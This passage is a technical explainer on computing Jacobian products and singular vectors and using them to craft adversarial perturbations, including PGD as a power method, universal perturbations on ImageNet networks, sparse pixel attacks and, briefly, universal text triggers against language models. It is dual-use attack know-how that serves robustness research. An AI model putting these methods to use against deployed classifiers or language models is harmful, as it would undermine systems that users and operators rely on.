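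The two-sweep method can need more computation and memory than real forward mode. If every step is run, it takes a forward pass and two backward sweeps, about three evaluations instead of two, and it has to keep the recorded values. Software that builds the whole computation as a graph before running it can skip the first sweep's numerical work, since the values of g don't affect the answer, but software that executes each operation immediately can't. *Forward-mode redundant?*, a discussion on the forum of the statistics software Stan, quotes the inventor's caveat that the basic trick is significantly less efficient than a dedicated forward mode when reverse mode is implemented like Stan's.

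Which method is faster in practice depends on how well a library implements each mode. Balestriero and Baraniuk timed both methods in version 2.4 of TensorFlow, Google's deep learning library. On one of their graphics cards, a Titan X, forward mode took 10% to 63% longer than two reverse-mode products for every network on which both methods ran. Forward mode needs fewer operations, so the likely cause is TensorFlow's implementation of it.

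PyTorch and JAX, a numerical computing library from Google, now both have forward mode. JAX's documentation describes its implementations of forward and reverse mode as efficient and general, and its familiar gradient function uses reverse mode. PyTorch offers forward mode through `torch.func.jvp`. According to the PyTorch tutorial on Jacobians, which is for version 2.0 or later, forward mode doesn't have to save intermediate values for a backward sweep, but PyTorch's implementation may not cover every operation. When an operation isn't covered, the tutorial computes products with second derivatives by replacing forward mode with a second reverse-mode product. An attacker who needs Jv from a network with an unsupported layer can similarly use the two-sweep method.

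### Freezing the activation pattern

Balestriero and Baraniuk also proposed a way to compute JVPs without any automatic differentiation. It works for networks whose activation functions are piecewise linear, such as ReLU and max pooling. If the on/off pattern stays fixed at the one for x, the network becomes a linear function plus a constant. Call this frozen network f_x. Then

Jv = f_x(v) − f_x(0),

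because the subtraction removes the constant that comes from the biases.

To implement the method, a programmer puts x, v and a vector of zeros into one batch and replaces each activation function with one that applies x's activation pattern to all three. Evaluating the modified network on this batch gives f(x), f_x(v) and f_x(0). The small network has no biases, so f_x(0) is zero, and f_x(v) is (3, 4). Batch normalisation is also linear plus a constant at inference, so the method can handle it too.

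The paper's main theorem contains a different formula, f(x) − f_x(v − x), which is wrong and gives (7, 4) for the small network. The description of the code instead subtracts f_x(0) from f_x(v), which gives the correct product.

The paper reports that the method was about twice as fast as the best alternative, on average over 13 network architectures. The main experiment used two graphics cards and two input sizes, and the average speed-ups for the four combinations ranged from 1.57 to 2.08. A recurrent network raised three of these averages considerably, with speed-ups between 5.6 and 7. The other twelve architectures had speed-ups from 1.09 to 3.43. At the larger input size, the alternative that computed the full Jacobian ran out of memory on every network. The timings are from 2021 and used TensorFlow 2.4 for comparison, so they don't show how the method would perform against current versions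 of PyTorch or JAX.

The method triples the number of inputs, and its speed depends on a graphics card processing them in parallel. In tests of individual operations, Balestriero and Baraniuk found that the extra inputs and modified activation functions increased running time by at most about 50%. On a processor that is already fully occupied, the method would take closer to three times as long.

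Fast JVPs can also measure a network's overall sensitivity. If the entries of v are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of Jv is, on average, the sum of the squared entries of J. In the small network, that sum is 9 + 1 + 16 + 0 = 26. If each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, Jv is (4, 4) or (2, 4), up to an overall sign, and the squared lengths 32 and 20 average 26. Balestriero and Baraniuk computed 100 random samples for a U-Net, a network with image-sized output, in 0.013 seconds. This average indicates how strongly the outputs react to random input changes, but it doesn't identify the direction an attacker should take.

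The frozen network computes only products with J. It can replace forward-mode differentiation in attacks that use products with both J and Jᵀ, but it doesn't help with FGSM or PGD, which need Jᵀu.

### Finite differences

The central differences from the previous section estimate one column of J from two evaluations of the network. The same method gives an approximate JVP in any direction v:

Jv ≈ (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h.

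The approximation has two sources of error. The first is truncation error, which comes from the curvature of f and is proportional to h² for a smooth function. For eˣ at x = 0, where the true derivative is 1, the estimate is too high by 0.17% with h = 0.1 and by 0.0017% with h = 0.01. The second is rounding error. When h is small, the two outputs are almost equal, so subtracting them cancels most of their digits, and dividing by 2h magnifies the rounding error that remains. With h = 0.000001 and outputs rounded to 32-bit precision, the estimate for eˣ is 0.983, which is 1.7% too low.

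The best step is a compromise between these errors. For a function whose value and derivatives are close to 1, the error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about

h²/6 + (6 · 10⁻⁸)/h.

This error bound is smallest at h ≈ 0.006, where it is about 0.00002. The one-sided formula, (f(x + hv) − f(x)) / h, has a truncation error proportional to h, and its smallest error bound is about 30 times as large. Ye gives the one-sided formula for partial derivatives and concludes that its errors make it unsuitable for large problems such as training a network. Automatic differentiation has no step size to choose, and its only error is ordinary rounding.

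ReLU networks behave differently because they are piecewise linear. If x + hv and x − hv both have the same activation pattern as x, there is no truncation error, and a larger step only reduces the effect of rounding. In the small network with v = (1, 0), this holds for any h below 1. With h = 1.5, x − hv is (−0.5, 2), which has a different pattern. The outputs at x + hv and x − hv are (9.5, 10) and (4, −1.5), so the estimate is (1.83, 3.83) instead of (3, 4). In a large network with many units close to switching, even a short step can change the pattern, and the rule that the error shrinks with h² no longer applies.

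Finite differences also give no efficient way to compute Jᵀu. An evaluation shows how all the outputs respond to one change of the input, but an attack gradient describes how one combination of outputs responds to every input. An estimate of Jv gives the attacker only u · (Jv), the component of the attack gradient along v, so assembling the whole gradient takes n directions. Forward mode has the same limitation, and *You Only Linearize Once* counts n evaluations for a gradient computed that way. Central differences therefore take as many evaluations for one attack gradient as for the full Jacobian. Reverse mode takes one forward pass and one backward sweep.

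## Finding the input direction that changes the output most

A loss gradient takes one VJP because the loss fixes the output weights u in advance. An attacker who wants to change the output of a denoiser or autoencoder as much as possible often has no such weights, and instead looks for the input direction that J stretches most. This search uses products with both J and Jᵀ.

### Singular vectors and the power method

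In the small network, the input directions of length 1 form a circle. Multiplying each of them by J turns the circle into an ellipse, whose longest half-axis is 5.04 and whose shortest is 0.79. These two lengths are the singular values of J, σ₁ and σ₂. The input direction that J sends to the end of the longest half-axis is the top right singular vector, v₁. The direction of that half-axis among the outputs is the top left singular vector, u₁. A larger matrix has more singular values, and each of them satisfies

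Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ and Jᵀuᵢ = σᵢvᵢ.

The vectors vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the uᵢ. The largest singular value, σ₁, is also called the spectral norm of J. In the linear approximation, an input step of length ε changes the output by at most εσ₁. If σ₁ is larger than σ₂, only a step along v₁ reaches this maximum.

To find v₁, write any direction v as a sum of components aᵢvᵢ. Multiplying by J scales each component by σᵢ and turns vᵢ into uᵢ. Multiplying by Jᵀ scales it by σᵢ again and turns it back:

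JᵀJv = σ₁²a₁v₁ + σ₂²a₂v₂ + …

The component along v₁ grows most. The power method repeats this step until the other components are negligible:

1. Start from a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute the JVP w = Jv. The length of w is the current estimate of σ₁.
3. Compute the VJP Jᵀw.
4. Divide the result by its length to get the new v, and return to step 2 until the estimate stops rising.

In the small network, starting from v = (1, 0) gives a JVP of (3, 4), which has length 5. The VJP is Jᵀ(3, 4) = (25, 3), and dividing this by its length gives (0.993, 0.119). J stretches this new direction by a factor of 5.037, which already equals σ₁ to three decimal places. The exact singular vector is (0.993, 0.122).

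### Convergence and cost

Each round multiplies the ratio of v's component along v₂ to its component along v₁ by (σ₂/σ₁)². This factor is 0.025 in the small network, so a single round reduces the angle between v and v₁ from 7.0 to 0.18 degrees. The estimate of σ₁ improves faster, because its error is proportional to the square of the angle.

Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close. If (σ₂/σ₁)² is 0.9 and the components along v₁ and v₂ start out equal, it takes 44 rounds to shrink the v₂ component to 1% of the v₁ component. This matters little to an attacker who only wants a large output change, since J stretches v₂ 95% as much as v₁.

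A block version of the method finds the k most stretched directions together. Each round multiplies k directions and then makes them perpendicular again, because otherwise they would all turn towards v₁. The speed of convergence to v₁ depends on σₖ₊₁ instead of σ₂, so close singular values among the first k no longer slow it down.

Lanczos-type methods use the same products but keep the vectors from every round and find the combination of them that J stretches most. In the example with a ratio of 0.9, a standard bound guarantees that this combination reaches the 1% level after 9 rounds instead of 44. Each stored vector has only n numbers, or 0.7 MB for the segmentation network.

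*JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the time and memory these products take on FLUX.1-schnell, a large image generator. The paper uses them to get more varied images from a single prompt, rather than to attack the generator, by shifting its starting noise along the directions that change its output most. On an A100 graphics card, one evaluation of the network took 0.31 seconds, a JVP by finite differences took 0.62 seconds, and a JVP followed by a VJP took 1.30 seconds. Memory rose from 22.3 GB for the JVP to 35.4 GB for the pair, as expected from the values that reverse mode has to record.

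The generator's noise and output each have 65,536 values at the tested resolution, so the full Jacobian would take 17 GB to store. Estimating it column by column from one-sided differences would take about 5.6 hours at the measured speed, while ten rounds of the power method for one direction would take 13 seconds.

### Large output changes and changed labels

The most stretched direction, v₁, can be a poor choice for attacking a classifier. In the small network, a step of length 1 along v₁ raises class 1's score by 3.10 and class 2's by 3.97, so class 1's lead shrinks by only 0.87. The predicted class changes at an l2 distance of 1.15 along v₁, compared with 0.71 along the margin gradient, (1, −1).

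Even the direction that J stretches least, (0.122, −0.993), is better than v₁ for changing the predicted class. J stretches it by a factor of only 0.79, but a step in that direction lowers the score of class 1 and raises that of class 2, so the predicted class changes at a distance of 0.90.

The attacker also has to choose a sign. Jv and J(−v) have the same length, so the power method may return −v₁, and a short step in that direction increases class 1's lead. Against a regression network, both signs change the output by the same amount in the linear approximation.

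### Other limits on the perturbation

An attacker may limit the input change in the l_p norm and measure the output change in the l_q norm, where p and q may differ. The (p, q)-operator norm of J is the largest value of ‖Jv‖_q when ‖v‖_p = 1. The spectral norm is the case p = q = 2. Setting p or q to 1 uses the l1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values.

Roth and colleagues list nine cases and how hard each one is to compute. The table adds the values for the small network.

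| Input norm | Output l1 | Output l2 | Output l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | largest l1 norm of a column: 7 | largest l2 norm of a column: 5 | largest absolute entry: 4 |
| l2 | NP-hard: 7.07 | top singular value: 5.04 | largest l2 norm of a row: 4 |
| l-infinity | NP-hard: 8 | NP-hard: 5.66 | largest l1 norm of a row: 4 |

Under an l-infinity limit, at least one best perturbation changes every input by the full amount, so the problem is to choose a sign for each input. With two inputs there are two choices to compare, since reversing every sign doesn't affect the length of the output change. In the small network, (1, 1) changes the output by (4, 4), which has length 5.66, and (1, −1) changes it by (2, 4), which has length 4.47. An image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸³ choices.

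Five of the six easy cases use the rows or columns of J, so they are easy when the matrix is available. Without it, recovering the rows or columns of the segmentation network's Jacobian takes 184,320 products, while the power method may need only a few dozen to find the top singular value.

Roth and colleagues also give a generalised power method for all nine cases. It still computes one JVP, w = Jv, and one VJP, z = Jᵀu, in each round, but it rescales the results differently:

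u = sign(w) · |w|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1)

v = sign(z) · |z|^(r−1) / ‖z‖_r^(r−1), where 1/p + 1/r = 1.

These operations apply to each entry separately. For q = 2, the formula divides w by its length. For q = 1, it keeps only the signs of w, and in the limit q = ∞ it keeps only the largest entry, as 1 or −1. The rule for v reverses this order, so an l-infinity limit on the input keeps the signs of z, as in FGSM, and an l1 limit keeps only the largest entry.

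No round can reduce ‖Jv‖_q. The vector u is chosen so that u · (Jv) equals ‖Jv‖_q, and the new v makes u · (Jv) as large as the input limit allows. However, the method may stop too early. Take the matrix

```
[ 2  1 ]
[ 0  2 ]
```

with an l-infinity limit on the input and the l2 norm on the output. From v = (1, −1), the JVP is (1, −2). The VJP is proportional to (2, −3), whose signs are again (1, −1). The method stays there with an output change of 2.24, although (1, 1) would give 3.61. In the NP-hard cases it is therefore only a heuristic, and an attacker should try several starting points.

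### PGD as a power method

PGD can carry out this iteration without any forward-mode differentiation. Suppose the attacker maximises the output-difference loss, ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖_q, under an l_p limit of ε on d. Roth and colleagues prove that PGD then performs the generalised power method exactly, under three conditions:

- Every allowed perturbation stays within the linear region around x.
- The step size α tends to infinity.
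- Both p and q are 1, 2 or infinity.

Under the first condition, f(x + d) − f(x) equals Jd, so subtracting the original output from the output at the perturbed input gives the JVP. The backward pass gives the VJP with the same J in every round. The second condition removes the influence of earlier rounds, because when the step is very long, the projection back into the allowed set depends only on the step's direction. The new perturbation is then ε times the new v.

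In the small network, let the l2 limit be 0.1 and start from d = (0.1, 0). The scores change from (5, 4) to (5.3, 4.4), a difference of (0.3, 0.4). Multiplying this difference by Jᵀ gives (2.5, 0.3), and rescaling to length 0.1 gives 0.1 · (0.993, 0.119). The first round of the power method gives the same direction.

Gradient ascent with an ordinary step size makes slower progress than the power method. If the loss is half the squared l2 difference, its gradient within one linear region is JᵀJd, so each step replaces d with d + αJᵀJd before projecting. In the small network, a step with α = 0.1 shrinks the relative size of the unwanted component to 0.30 times its previous value, while a power-method step shrinks it to 0.025 times.

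The linear region around x = (1, 2) contains every perturbation with l2 length below 1. With a limit of 0.9, the output-difference attack ends at a perturbation of 0.9v₁ or −0.9v₁. Class 1 still leads by 0.22 with 0.9v₁, and its lead with −0.9v₁ is larger than at x. An attack on the margin with the same limit succeeds. The theorem thus describes the direction PGD finds for this loss, which is not necessarily the best direction for changing a label.

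The theorem mainly compares two ways of training a robust network. Adversarial training adds the attack's loss to the training objective, while operator-norm regularisation penalises the (p, q)-operator norm of J at each training image. The two objectives agree if the attack uses the output-difference loss, the theorem's conditions hold, and the penalty has the matching weight.

### Perturbations and singular vectors on CIFAR-10

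Roth and colleagues tested these ideas on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and repeated the robustness tests on a larger residual network. They trained the networks in four ways: normally, on adversarial images, with a penalty on the operator norm of J at the training images, and with a penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weights. They chose the strength of each penalty so that the network's accuracy on clean images matched that of the adversarially trained network.

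The default attack was PGD with 10 steps. To see how its perturbations were oriented, the researchers extracted the full Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer at test images. They computed all its singular vectors, because the power method would have given only the top one. For every training method, the perturbations aligned strongly with the top singular vectors and less with those that had smaller singular values. A network with random weights did not show this alignment.

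The attack maximised cross-entropy, which the theorem does not cover, but a similar tendency follows from the formula for any gradient:

Jᵀu = σ₁(u · u₁)v₁ + σ₂(u · u₂)v₂ + …

The gradient of any loss gives extra weight to v₁, because v₁ has the largest singular value. In the small network, the margin's output weights, (−1, 1), are almost perpendicular to u₁, with a cosine of 0.12, but the margin's gradient still has a cosine of 0.62 with v₁. An attack can therefore align strongly with v₁ on CIFAR-10 and still be better than v₁ at changing labels.

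The training results support the theorem more directly. The adversarially trained network and the one with the data-dependent penalty were equally robust over a range of perturbation sizes, and both were far more robust than the normally trained network. The penalty on each layer's weights made little difference.

The spectral norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their spectral norms. The layer penalty relies on this bound, which can be very loose. In the small network, the two weight matrices have spectral norms of 2.49 and 5.90, so the bound is 14.7, almost three times the true value of 5.04. Much of the excess comes from the third hidden unit, which has large output weights but is off at this input.

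Roth and colleagues also use the power method to explain why training on one-step attacks does not protect a network from iterative ones. A single gradient comes from one backward pass with weights u fixed by the loss, and it is generally not close to the top singular vector v₁. The alignment results fit this explanation, but the margin example shows that a gradient can be far from v₁ without being weak.

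### Starting where the gradient is zero

The output-difference loss is never negative and is zero at d = 0, so the unperturbed input is a minimum. The gradient of half the squared loss is Jᵀ(f(x + d) − f(x)), which is a VJP with u = f(x + d) − f(x). At d = 0, u is zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD started at x would never move.

Balda and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a random point near x. A tiny shift is enough in the linear approximation, because JᵀJd has the same direction for d = (0.001, 0) as for d = (0.1, 0). For an autoencoder, the attacker can also use the input as the correct output. The reconstruction error is rarely zero, so u is usually nonzero at the unperturbed input.

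The iterative attack takes a fixed number of steps, each using an equal share of the allowed perturbation. The alternative, maximising ‖Jd‖ directly, requires storing J and, in the l2 case, computing an eigenvalue decomposition of JᵀJ. The power method avoids both requirements in the l2 case.

For the l-infinity case, they propose a greedy method. It goes through the columns of J from longest to shortest, giving the first a plus sign and each later column the sign that points it in the same general direction as the signed sum so far. For the two-by-two matrix on which the power method stopped early, the greedy method finds the best answer, (1, 1). Like the power method, it isn't guaranteed to find the best answer in general, and it needs every column of J.

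Balda and colleagues tested both approaches on autoencoders for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on a network that colours grey-scale photographs. They measured the damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the output, averaged over 20 images. A 10-decibel drop in PSNR means a tenfold increase in mean squared error.

On the MNIST autoencoder, maximising ‖Jd‖ once was competitive with the iterative gradient attacks. The autoencoder removed random noise from an example image but not the adversarial perturbation. On the colouring network, one linear approximation was not enough, as repeated gradient steps lowered the PSNR by over 10 decibels more than a single step did. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder resisted changes to a single pixel, but changing 100 of the image's 1,024 pixels did noticeably more damage than randomly changing the same number.

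The researchers conclude that autoencoders are somewhat robust to adversarial noise, but that other regression networks may not be. The experiments used only three networks and averaged each result over only 20 images, so they can't separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture.

### When the correct output changes too

A large output change can be correct. For example, a neural operator is a network used as a fast substitute for a numerical solver. It takes a function, such as the initial state of a fluid, and predicts the solution of a differential equation. Changing the initial state also changes the correct solution, so an accurate network has to be sensitive to the same changes as the solver.

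Sun (2025, revised 2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, therefore studies the Jacobian of the error, which is the network's Jacobian minus the solver's. Suppose the small network approximates a function whose Jacobian at the same input is

```
[ 3  1   ]
[ 4  0.5 ]
```

The error's Jacobian then has a single nonzero entry, −0.5, in the second column, so the error changes only with the second input. But the network's top singular vector lies almost entirely along the first input.

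Sun compared attacks that maximise three losses: the output-difference loss, the distance to the solver's solution for the original input, and the distance to the solver's solution for the perturbed input. The third loss needs a VJP through the solver as well as one through the network. The table shows the error after each attack, measured against the solver's solution for the perturbed input. Burgers' equation describes a simplified fluid in one dimension, and the Navier–Stokes equations here describe a fluid in two. Each error is an average over 50 inputs for Burgers and 20 for Navier–Stokes.

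| Equation and l2 limit | Output difference | Solver, original input | Solver, perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 126.8 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 |

On Burgers, raising the perturbation limit eightfold did not make the output-difference attack more effective. The larger perturbations presumably changed the network's output and the solver's in much the same way. The attack that used the solver at the perturbed input caused more than seven times as much error at the larger limit.

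The top singular value can also be a misleading measure of robustness, even when it comes from the error's Jacobian. Sun trained seven networks for Darcy flow, the movement of fluid through a porous material. The original network had the smallest top singular value, 0.0013, yet attacks increased its loss the most. The network trained on attacks with the solver in the loop had the largest value, 0.0024, and attacks increased its loss the least.

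The top singular vector is the input direction that moves the error vector furthest, but the loss increases only if the move makes the error vector longer. If e is the current error and E its Jacobian, the squared error grows fastest along Eᵀe for a small step. Computing Eᵀe takes a single VJP with u = e instead of a power iteration. The length of Eᵀe is also an imperfect measure of robustness. It correctly identified the most robust of the seven networks, but ranked the original network, the least robust, only fourth.

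Sun also tested the long steps that turn PGD into a power method. In the l2 version, each step replaces the previous perturbation with a full-length one in the direction of the current gradient. This found strong attacks within a few steps on Burgers and Darcy flow, but did much worse on Navier–Stokes than adding small steps together. Sun's explanation is that the loss has large areas of high error on Burgers and only narrow ones on Navier–Stokes.

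### Measuring the change in probabilities

For a classifier, the problem with v₁ was that much of the output change was common to both scores. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an attacker can avoid the problem by measuring how much the probabilities change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, do this with the matrix

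F = Σ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k and gₖ is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the input. For a small perturbation d, ½dᵀFd approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The top eigenvector of F is the direction that F only lengthens, and by the largest factor, λ. It is also the direction in which the probabilities change fastest. The paper uses the average of 1/λ over a dataset as a measure of robustness.

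F has n² entries, which take up 91 GB for an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid building F by storing one gradient per class and running the power method on these gradients. With K classes, this takes memory proportional to nK, and T rounds take time proportional to TnK. For 1,000 classes, the gradients take up 0.6 GB, as much as the full Jacobian.

A program can avoid storing the gradients as well. To multiply F by v, it computes the JVP w = Jv and subtracts the probability-weighted average of w's entries from each entry. It then multiplies each result by the probability of its class and applies Jᵀ to the resulting vector. Each round takes one JVP and one VJP, as in the ordinary power method.

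In the small network, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. Starting from v = (1, 0), the JVP is (3, 4) and its weighted average is 3.269. Subtracting the average and multiplying by the probabilities gives (−0.197, 0.197), and the VJP is then (0.197, −0.197). This vector points in the direction (1, −1), and moving the input a distance of 0.71 in that direction changes the predicted class. The method finds the direction in one round because, with two classes, F has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which is 0.393 here.

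The paper also derives σ₁² times the largest pₖ(1 − pₖ) as an upper bound on λ, but this bound is missing a factor of 2. For example, a network with one input x and logits (x, −x) violates it at x = 0. Both probabilities are then 0.5 and σ₁² is 2, so the bound is 0.5, but λ is 1.

The paper replaces σ₁ with a product of layer norms to rank four classifiers from least to most robust: DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. The missing factor does not affect this order because it is the same for all four. The looseness of the layer bounds is a bigger concern because it may differ between architectures. The paper calls the order a trend and reports that it largely agrees with the paper's experiments, in which DenseNet121 was the least robust and ViT-B-16 was among the most robust.

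λ also depends on how confident the network is. Multiplying all the output weights of the small network by 10 changes the scores to (50, 40). Every input keeps its predicted class, and the nearest change of class is still 0.71 away. But the probability of class 2 falls to about 0.00005 and λ falls from 0.393 to 0.009, so 1/λ rates the rescaled network 43 times as robust. The paper interprets high confidence as a sign of a stable region, which is wrong in this case. A comparison between networks by this measure is therefore only fair if their logits have similar scales.

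## One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a network misclassify many different inputs. An attacker computes it once and can then add it to any image. Researchers usually measure its effectiveness by the fooling rate, which is the share of test images whose predicted class the perturbation changes, regardless of the correct labels.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations with an algorithm that goes through a set of images one by one. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) explains that the algorithm skips every image on which the current perturbation already fools the classifier. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra change that moves the perturbed image across a class boundary, adds this change to the perturbation and projects the sum back into the allowed set.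 Khrulkov and Oseledets replaced this procedure with a search for one singular vector.

### Stacking the Jacobians

Their attack targets a hidden layer, on the assumption that a large change there will carry through to the predicted class. Let J(xⱼ) be the Jacobian of that layer's output at image xⱼ. The attacker looks for the perturbation d that maximises

Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)d‖_q^q, subject to ‖d‖_p = ε.

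This sum is the q-th power of ‖Sd‖_q, where S is the vertical stack of the Jacobians J(x₁), J(x₂) and so on. In the linear approximation, the best universal perturbation is therefore the direction that S stretches most, and the generalised power method from the previous section can search for it.

S would take up about 31 TB for 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, but the method needs only products with it. The product Sv consists of the separate products J(xⱼ)v, one below the other. If uⱼ is the part of u that belongs to image j, the transpose gives

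Sᵀu = J(x₁)ᵀu₁ + J(x₂)ᵀu₂ + …

A program can process one image at a time and add each VJP to a running total. The total has n numbers (0.6 MB for VGG-19), however many images the attacker uses. Khrulkov and Oseledets computed the JVPs with two reverse-mode products.

The small network can stand in for the hidden layer here, with its two scores as the layer's output. At the inputs (1, 2) and (−0.5, 2), its Jacobians are

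```
[ 3  1 ]        [ -4  1 ]
[ 4  0 ]        [  3  0 ]
```

With p = q = 2 and v = (1, 0), the JVPs are (3, 4) and (−4, 3). The VJPs are (25, 3) and (25, −4), which add up to (50, −1). Each input alone would tilt the direction slightly along the second coordinate, but the tilts have opposite signs and almost cancel, so the universal direction is close to (1, −0.02).

For the main experiments, Khrulkov and Oseledets set p to infinity and q to 10. Each round then raises the absolute value of every JVP entry to the ninth power, keeps the entry's sign, adds up the VJPs and keeps only the signs of the total. The finished perturbation therefore changes every pixel value by the full amount allowed. The large exponent also gives some images far more influence than others. An image whose layer response is twice as strong as another's contributes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much to the sum.

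FGSM is the special case of this method with one image and the loss in place of the hidden layer. S then has a single row, and the best perturbation under an l-infinity limit is the sign of the gradient.

### Results on ImageNet

In 2017, Khrulkov and Oseledets computed perturbations from 64 images and tested them on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They limited the perturbations to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 4% of the intensity range. The best fooling rates across several layers were 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50. The researchers compared the layers on the same test images, so an attacker who had to pick a layer in advance might do worse.

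On VGG-19, the attack reached a fooling rate of 56% with just 16 images, and larger batches raised the rate only slightly. Drawing a new batch during the power iteration made almost no difference. The method converged within about 60 rounds.

One round took roughly 0.06 seconds per image on a Tesla K80 graphics card. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that 30 rounds with 32 images take about a minute and give a fooling rate of about 60%. On the same hardware, the older algorithm took about 10 minutes with 128 images and reached roughly 20%. It needs around 3,000 images to match the new attack.

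With enough images, other methods did better. The survey by Chaubey and colleagues lists fooling rates on VGG-19 from the original papers. Three other attacks that used images reached 77.8% to 84.6%, while four that used no images reached 40.9% to 72.8%.

The method was also less effective on newer networks. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) repeated it on nine of them in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, with the same limit on the perturbation and 256 images. They chose the layer and q for each network using another 5,000 images. The fooling rate was 50% for ResNet-101 but between 13% and 36% for the other eight, including 26% for a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

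They also compared it with an attack that uses gradient ascent to maximize the actual change in the layer's output instead of the linear approximation. The singular-vector attack had the higher fooling rate on eight of the nine networks, all except ViT. The gradient attack was at a disadvantage because it used layers that suited a different attack. Still, the result doesn't suggest that the linear approximation is what limits the singular-vector method.

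### Large responses and fooled images

If a strong response in a hidden layer causes the errors, the layers with the largest singular values should give the best perturbations. Khrulkov and Oseledets published both numbers for four layers of each VGG network:

| Layer | VGG-16, singular value | VGG-16, fooling rate | VGG-19, singular value | VGG-19, fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
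| Block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the second pooling layer has the smallest singular value and the highest fooling rate. Within block 3, the fooling rate tends to rise with the singular value, but the layers also get deeper, so the table can't separate the two effects.

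Khrulkov and Oseledets acknowledge that the singular value doesn't rank layers, but suggest it may rank networks. They observe that singular values are generally largest in VGG-19 and smallest in ResNet-50, the same order as the best fooling rates. The two VGG networks don't fit this pattern in the table, where VGG-16 has the larger singular value at all four layers but VGG-19 has the higher best fooling rate.

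Part of the problem is that a hidden layer has no fixed scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs and the singular vector unchanged, but makes the singular value at the first of these layers 10 times as large.

Later layers may also discard much of the change. In the small network at (1, 2), the l2 direction that changes the three hidden values most is (0.97, 0.23). An attacker has to move about 1.3 in this direction to change the predicted class, compared with 0.71 along the margin gradient.

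### Why early layers work better

Khrulkov and Oseledets found that layers near the input generally gave better perturbations than layers near the output. The perturbations contain edge-like patterns, which the researchers suggest disrupt edge detection in a network's first layers. They point out that the patterns resemble images made to activate an edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet.

Another possible reason is that the Jacobians of different images are more similar in early layers. Before the first activation function, a network's Jacobian is the same for every image, so the direction that is best for one image is best for all. Each ReLU layer after that adds an on/off pattern that depends on the image, which makes the Jacobians less alike. This similarity may also explain why 16 images are almost as good as 64. But an early layer's Jacobian contains no information about the layers that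 follow, so the first layer isn't necessarily the best one to attack.

Later experiments gave similar results about depth. Kuvshinova and colleagues found that lower layers worked better across their networks, and that the first encoder layer worked best for ViT. *TRM-UAP* (2023), which describes an attack that uses no images, reports that limiting the attack to part of the network's feature layers made the perturbation generalise better to other networks.

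Edge detection would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since many image classifiers learn similar edge filters. The perturbation that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than the perturbations computed for those two networks did. The ResNet-50 perturbation fooled VGG-19 on only 38%.

The best value of q is less clear. On VGG-19, the fooling rate rose with q to about 63% near q = 5, but Kuvshinova and colleagues found that larger values were less effective for most of their networks. With q = 1, an image that responds twice as strongly contributes only twice as much to the sum, so a few images are less likely to determine the result than with larger q.

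Researchers have also attacked the hidden layers of language models. In *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023) disturb a hidden layer to search for triggers, which are short pieces of text that cause errors when added to many different inputs. According to the abstract, these triggers transferred between models better than those from a baseline attack, with an average gain of 9.3% in the fooling rate.

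### Changing only a few pixels

Kuvshinova and colleagues added a limit k on the number of pixels that the perturbation may change. Their algorithm, a truncated power iteration, adds one operation to each round:

1. Compute the JVP for each image and apply the power q − 1 to its entries, keeping their signs.
2. Add up the VJPs of all the images to get a vector z.
3. Keep the k entries of z with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
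4. Rescale the result. With p = infinity, this replaces each remaining entry by its sign.

The truncation in step 3 is the best choice for the current z, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best set of pixels overall. An early mistake can be hard to undo, so k starts high and falls gradually to its final value. The algorithm can also select square patches instead of single pixels.

Perturbations computed from 256 images and allowed to change 5% of the pixels had fooling rates of about 94% to 95% for three residual networks, 89% for DenseNet-161, 85% for Inception v3 and 52.5% for ViT. EfficientNet-B3 was the most robust, at 15%. A stricter measure, which counts only images that the network originally classified correctly, gives 47% for ViT and 10% for EfficientNet-B3.

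These rates are much higher than those of the original dense attack, but the sparse attack could change each selected pixel by the whole intensity range, whereas the dense attack could change pixels by only 10/255. Before pixels are clipped to valid intensities, the l2 norm of the sparse perturbation is up to 5.7 times that of the dense one. The sparse perturbation consists of visible black and white dots, although people can still recognise the objects in the pictures.

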